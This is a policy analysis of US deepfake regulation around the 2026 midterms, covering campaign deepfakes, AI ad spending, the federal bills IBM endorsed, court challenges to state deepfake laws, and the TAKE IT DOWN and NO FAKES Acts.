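Companies were still taking enforcement action. In October, OpenAI reported that it had stopped an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to write fake news articles, a kind of deception that the accord never covered. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, welcomed that case but described serious weaknesses that the Brennan Center found when it tested popular chatbots between February and October. The chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories. However,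 provenance and detection had been central to the industry's promises in 2024, and most of the chatbots couldn't recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. Some would still create fake election images.

The most visible deepfakes of the 2026 campaign came from political parties. In March the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released a video in which James Talarico, a Democratic candidate in Texas, appears to call "radicalised white men" the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat. Talarico never filmed it, according to Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026). Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) reported that such attack ads were "everywhere" by June and that campaigns that disclosed their use of AI did so voluntarily.

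A renewed accord might not have stopped ads like these. It committed platforms to safeguarding political expression and mainly addressed undisclosed fakes, so a party that labelled its video would have had a reasonable defence. But more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, according to a study cited by Rogelberg (2026) in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*.

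The number of AI ads grew quickly before the vote. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had identified at least 164 by early September (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). By mid-October it had counted 220, with at least $137 million spent on them (Greenwood, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, 2026). After the election, Deck reported a total of $187 million, with Republican-affiliated groups responsible for 90% of the ads.

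These totals cover every ad made or enhanced with AI, including any that used it only for a harmless background, so they can't show how many ads had a candidate saying something they never said. They also leave out fakes that nobody paid to promote. Some of the deception that autumn may not have needed AI. In late October, MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) described videos that used real people's names and photographs to smear two Democratic Senate candidates.

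## The bills IBM backed, the objections and the results

In a February 2024 statement, IBM asked lawmakers for the penalties that the Munich accord lacked and named three federal bills. It later praised a fourth, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the only one of the four to become law. A Senate committee approved the NO FAKES Act, one of the original three, in June 2026, when the current versions of the other two were still in committee. Any of the three that Congress doesn't pass by 3 January 2027, when its term ends, will lapse, although the sponsors can reintroduce it.

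### The ban on fakes of federal candidates

The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would ban knowingly distributing deceptive AI-generated images, audio or video of a candidate for federal office to influence an election or raise money. IBM cited U.S. Congress' *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2023), which two Democratic and two Republican senators proposed in September 2023. Under the current text, U.S. Congress' *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025), a fake is deceptive if a reasonable person would believe it shows something the candidate really said or did, or would get a fundamentally different impression from it than from the unaltered original.

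The candidate could sue whoever distributed the fake, for damages or a court order to stop. The candidate would need "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. The bill would exempt satire, parody, and news organisations that report on a fake and tell their audience that its authenticity is in doubt. It would place no duty on the companies that make AI tools.

The bill also leaves out one of the harms IBM had described. Montgomery and New wanted action on false voting information, but the bill covers only material about candidates. It probably wouldn't cover a synthetic recording that gives the wrong polling day and mentions no candidate.

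The main objection is that the First Amendment protects political speech, often even when it is false. Courts have not considered the federal bill but have considered similar state laws, starting with California's.

In July 2024, Christopher Kohls, a commentator who posts as "Mr Reagan", published a video labelled as parody in which an AI-generated version of Kamala Harris's voice says she is "the ultimate diversity hire". California's governor denounced the video and then signed AB 2839, a law against "materially deceptive" election media, and Kohls sued. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down the law in *Kohls v. Bonta* on 29 August 2025.

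Judge John Mendez applied strict scrutiny, the test for laws that restrict speech because of its content. It requires the government to use the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest. Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest, citing the Biden robocall and research on how deepfakes affect voters. But he found that the state had not used the least restrictive means, partly because defamation, privacy and copyright law already offered remedies. Montgomery had made much the same point to the Senate in 2023, saying existing common law could handle most AI harms. IBM's general view of AI liability therefore helps opponents of an election bill it wanted Congress to pass.

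The federal bill is narrower than AB 2839 on who can sue and on satire, but it reaches further on the other two points in this table:

| | Federal bill | California's AB 2839 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | The candidate concerned | The government and anyone who receives the fake |
| Fakes that help a candidate | Banned | Allowed |
| Satire and parody | Exempt | Exempt only with a disclaimer |
| Harm | No need to show any | Likely harm is enough |

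The federal bill also bans fakes that help a candidate, which makes it broader but probably easier to defend, because Mendez considered it viewpoint discrimination to punish only fakes that hurt one. He suggested letting only candidates "actually harmed" by false speech sue. The bill lets only candidates sue, but it doesn't require that they were harmed. He also suggested a ban on false claims about when, where and how to vote, which the bill mostly leaves out. The bill would have a better chance in court than AB 2839 did, but a judge would probably still apply strict scrutiny to it.

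Mendez also ruled against a companion law, AB 2655, which would have made platforms remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). That law conflicted with Section 230, according to The Washington Times (2025). Congress could avoid this conflict because Section 230 is a federal law, to which it can make exceptions. California appealed in September 2025. The challengers defended the ruling on AB 2655 in their March 2026 reply, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page kept by Kohls's lawyers.

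Judges elsewhere have also sided with the challengers. In January 2026 a federal judge struck down Hawaii's ban on deceptive election media because it discriminated by content and speaker (The Washington Times, 2026). Montana's milder law required a disclaimer on negative political ads with AI-generated content, and a judge found it likely unconstitutional, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). That September ruling protects only a former legislator and a political committee, according to *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026).

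Minnesota's law is harsher than any of these, but it is still in force because the courts have not yet decided whether it is constitutional. Under the law, it is a crime within 90 days of an election, or in certain other periods, to spread a realistic deepfake of someone without their consent in order to injure a candidate or influence the election. State and local candidates who break the law forfeit their nomination or office.

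Kohls also challenged this law, together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared his Harris video without the parody label. On 9 February 2026 a federal appeals court held that Kohls lacked standing, the right to bring the case, because a video labelled as parody was not a deepfake under the statute. Franson had standing, but the court refused to block the law while her case continued because she had waited 16 months to challenge a law she had voted for. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) quotes the judges as saying they do not sit "to dispense guidance" on questions they don't need to decide.

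A judge threw out a statement by the state's expert because it cited an article that ChatGPT had invented, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024). In the statement, the expert explained why free speech alone can't counter deepfakes.

Elon Musk's company X brought the other Minnesota case, *X Corp. v. Ellison*, arguing that the law violates the Constitution and conflicts with Section 230. In July 2025 the court put the constitutional claims on hold and let the Section 230 claim continue, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). That December, Judge Laura Provinzino denied X's request for an early ruling in its favor because the company had not shown that the law could harm it (Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison*). According to FindLaw's explanation of the ruling, users who spread fakes may face charges,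 but X would not. X amended its complaint, and in September 2026 Minnesota asked the judge to dismiss the new version on the same ground, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

LegiScan's tracking page, *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act*, lists no action on the federal bill since its referral to the Senate Rules Committee in March 2025. The lawyer Matthew Shapanka still described an "absence of federal rules" two months before the vote, in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*.

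### Two approaches to intimate deepfakes

In 2024, IBM gave its firmest backing to the Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act. The version it endorsed went to the House Judiciary Committee in May 2023 and no further, according to The Lobby News' *Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act*. Representative Joe Morelle introduced a new version in March 2025, according to U.S. Congress' *Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act* (2025).

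Under the 2025 text, a person shown in a sexual deepfake could sue anyone who disclosed it while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that the person shown hadn't consented. Consent would have to be in a signed, plainly written agreement, and agreeing to have an image made would not count as agreeing to its release. A victim could recover the defendant's profits, punitive damages and legal costs, plus either actual losses or a flat $150,000. The court could also let the victim sue under a pseudonym. Victims could not sue over good-faith reports to the police, disclosures in legal proceedings, attempts to help them or matters of legitimate public concern.

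The bill would also make disclosure, or the threat of it, a crime. The offender would have to intend harm or harassment, or know or recklessly ignore that harm would follow. The maximum sentence would be two years, or ten if the fake could be expected to facilitate violence or affect government proceedings, including the running of an election.

A label saying that the image is fake would be no defence. In Minnesota, by contrast, Kohls's parody label meant that the election law did not cover his video. The difference is reasonable, because a label can correct a false belief about what a politician said but does little for someone depicted in fake pornography.

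Security Boulevard's *Congress Responds to Deepfake Nudes* (2024) criticized the earlier version for leaving unclear whom the remedies were meant to reach. The 2025 text applies them to the person who disclosed the image and gives platforms no duty to remove it. Since 2022, federal law has let victims sue people who publish intimate images of them, but such cases are slow and expensive, and victims don't always know who posted the image, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Leads Colleagues in Unveiling Landmark Bill to Protect Victims*. A guaranteed $150,000 makes a lawsuit more worthwhile, but only if the victim can identify the defendant and the defendant can pay.

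The TAKE IT DOWN Act, introduced in 2024, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish non-consensual intimate imagery, whether real or AI-generated. It also helps victims when nobody knows who uploaded the image, because platforms must remove the material within 48 hours of a victim's valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty.

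IBM was the only individual technology company on the bill's original list of backers. Meta, Microsoft and TikTok had joined by the time of the committee vote that summer. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Broad Coalition Urges Swift Passage of Sen. Cruz's TAKE IT DOWN Act*, published at the time of the vote, included a statement from Montgomery. She applauded the senators for a bill that "would create strong criminal and civil liability" for people who distribute such images or threaten to. She didn't mention the duty on platforms. Her reference to civil liability is puzzling, because the act gives victims no new right to sue.

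The Senate passed the bill unanimously in February 2025, the House passed it in April, and President Trump signed it on 19 May. The table compares the result with what IBM asked for in February 2024.

| Measure | Did IBM ask for it? | Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act | TAKE IT DOWN Act (now law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalties for distribution | Yes, for real and fake images | Fakes only | Real and fake images |
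| Criminal penalties for threats | Yes | Fakes only | Real and fake images |
| A victim's right to sue | Yes | Fakes only | No |
| Heavier sentences when the victim is a minor | Yes | No | Yes |
| Removal by platforms | No | No | Within 48 hours |

IBM therefore got the criminal law it wanted, but through a different bill from the one it had endorsed, and along with a platform duty it had not requested. Federal law still lacks a clear right to sue over fakes, and the DEFIANCE Act is now the bill closest to providing one. It passed the Senate on 13 January 2026 and would offer damages of $150,000, or $250,000 in aggravated cases, according to Terms.Law's *DEFIANCE Act*. It would apply to people who make or solicit sexual deepfakes as well as those who share them. The House version was still in the Judiciary Committee in June 2026 (PolicySoup's *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*), as was Morelle's bill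 (PolicySoup's *Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act*).

The main fear about the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which digital rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation raised before it passed, is that platforms will remove lawful material. A platform that ignores a valid request risks action by the FTC, while the act protects one that removes a lawful picture in good faith, so it is safer to delete reported material than to leave it up while checking. Someone could use a false report to remove legal pornography or a news photograph, and the act gives the person who posted it no procedure to have it restored.

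Supporters reply that the act covers a narrow class of images. A computer-generated image counts only if a reasonable person would take it for a realistic depiction of the individual. This limits what the law forbids, but a platform with two days to decide may still delete more than it has to.

The removal duty took effect only in May 2026. As of December, it is unclear how many lawful images platforms have wrongly removed or whether the FTC has penalised any company.

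### The right to one's own voice and face

When IBM endorsed the NO FAKES Act in February 2024, the bill was only a discussion draft. Four senators had released it the previous October, after a song with AI imitations of Drake and The Weeknd drew hundreds of thousands of listens, according to *Senators Coons, Blackburn, Klobuchar, Tillis announce draft of bill to protect voice* (2023), from Senator Chris Coons's office. The draft would have made people liable for producing or distributing an unauthorised digital replica of someone's performance. It excluded documentaries, criticism, parody and other uses that the First Amendment protects.

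The senators formally introduced the bill in July 2024 and again in April 2025, when OpenAI, Google and Amazon backed it alongside IBM, according to IPWatchdog's *NO FAKES Act Reintroduced to Support from Both Big Tech and Creators*. Another version, described in IPWatchdog's *NO FAKES Reintroduced with More Protections for Libraries and Researchers*, followed in May 2026. On 18 June the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously, with IBM still listed as an endorser.

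The bill now covers everyone, not just performers. It would give each person a federal right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or likeness. People could license that right during their lifetime but not sign it away, and it could last for up to 70 years after their death. Anyone who distributes an unauthorised replica would be liable, as would a platform that hosts one knowing it is unauthorised. According to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, the bill would also override future state laws on digital replicas. This fits IBM's preference for a single federal rule.

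A candidate whose voice or likeness was cloned could also use this right, unless the fake fell under the exclusions for political comment or parody. If the election bill never passes, the NO FAKES Act might provide some of the protection that bill was meant to offer.

The Chamber of Progress made the sharpest criticism, predicting in 2024 that platforms and cloud services would have to monitor everything their users post and that teachers would need permission to make classroom materials.

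Later versions of the bill address some of these objections. The monitoring complaint is now the weakest, because the bill doesn't require online services to watch for replicas. They must remove one after proper notice, "as soon as is technically and practically feasible", according to IPWatchdog's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*. That clause was already in the 2025 version. The 2026 changes added a counter-notice, which lets users challenge a removal, and exemptions for libraries, archives and research institutions. The counter-notice improves on the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which has nothing similar. But the new exemptions don't obviously cover a schoolteacher, and a cautious service could still remove a lawful parody first and leave its creator to object.

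The committee vote sent the bill to the full Senate, where Coons hoped it would pass "soon". There is no sign that it had become law by December 2026.

### How much difference IBM made

IBM's documented role consists of public endorsements and statements. Companies that lobby Congress must file quarterly reports on the issues and bills they raised, but it is unclear whether IBM's reports name these four bills. Even if they do, IBM was not required to disclose which side it took or what changes it requested.

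The results give little reason to credit IBM. The bill it endorsed most strongly in February 2024 has stayed in committee, and Montgomery's call two months later to pass the election bill had no visible effect. The NO FAKES Act has gone further, but the major record companies, Hollywood studios and performers' unions also support it.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act had an even broader coalition. *The TAKE IT DOWN Act List of Supporting Organizations*, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, has 124 entries, including police associations, victims' groups, sports leagues and most of the large social platforms. IBM is number 30. Before the House vote, more than 185 organisations signed a letter to its leaders, and the president and first lady backed the bill. Meta, Google, Amazon and X sent a separate letter with several industry groups, and IBM is not among the signatories named in the committee's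 *ICYMI*.

IBM's support may have mattered most at the start, when the sponsors could point to a well-known technology company before the big platforms had joined. But TechNet, a technology trade group, was also on the first list of supporters, so the bill would have had some industry support without IBM.
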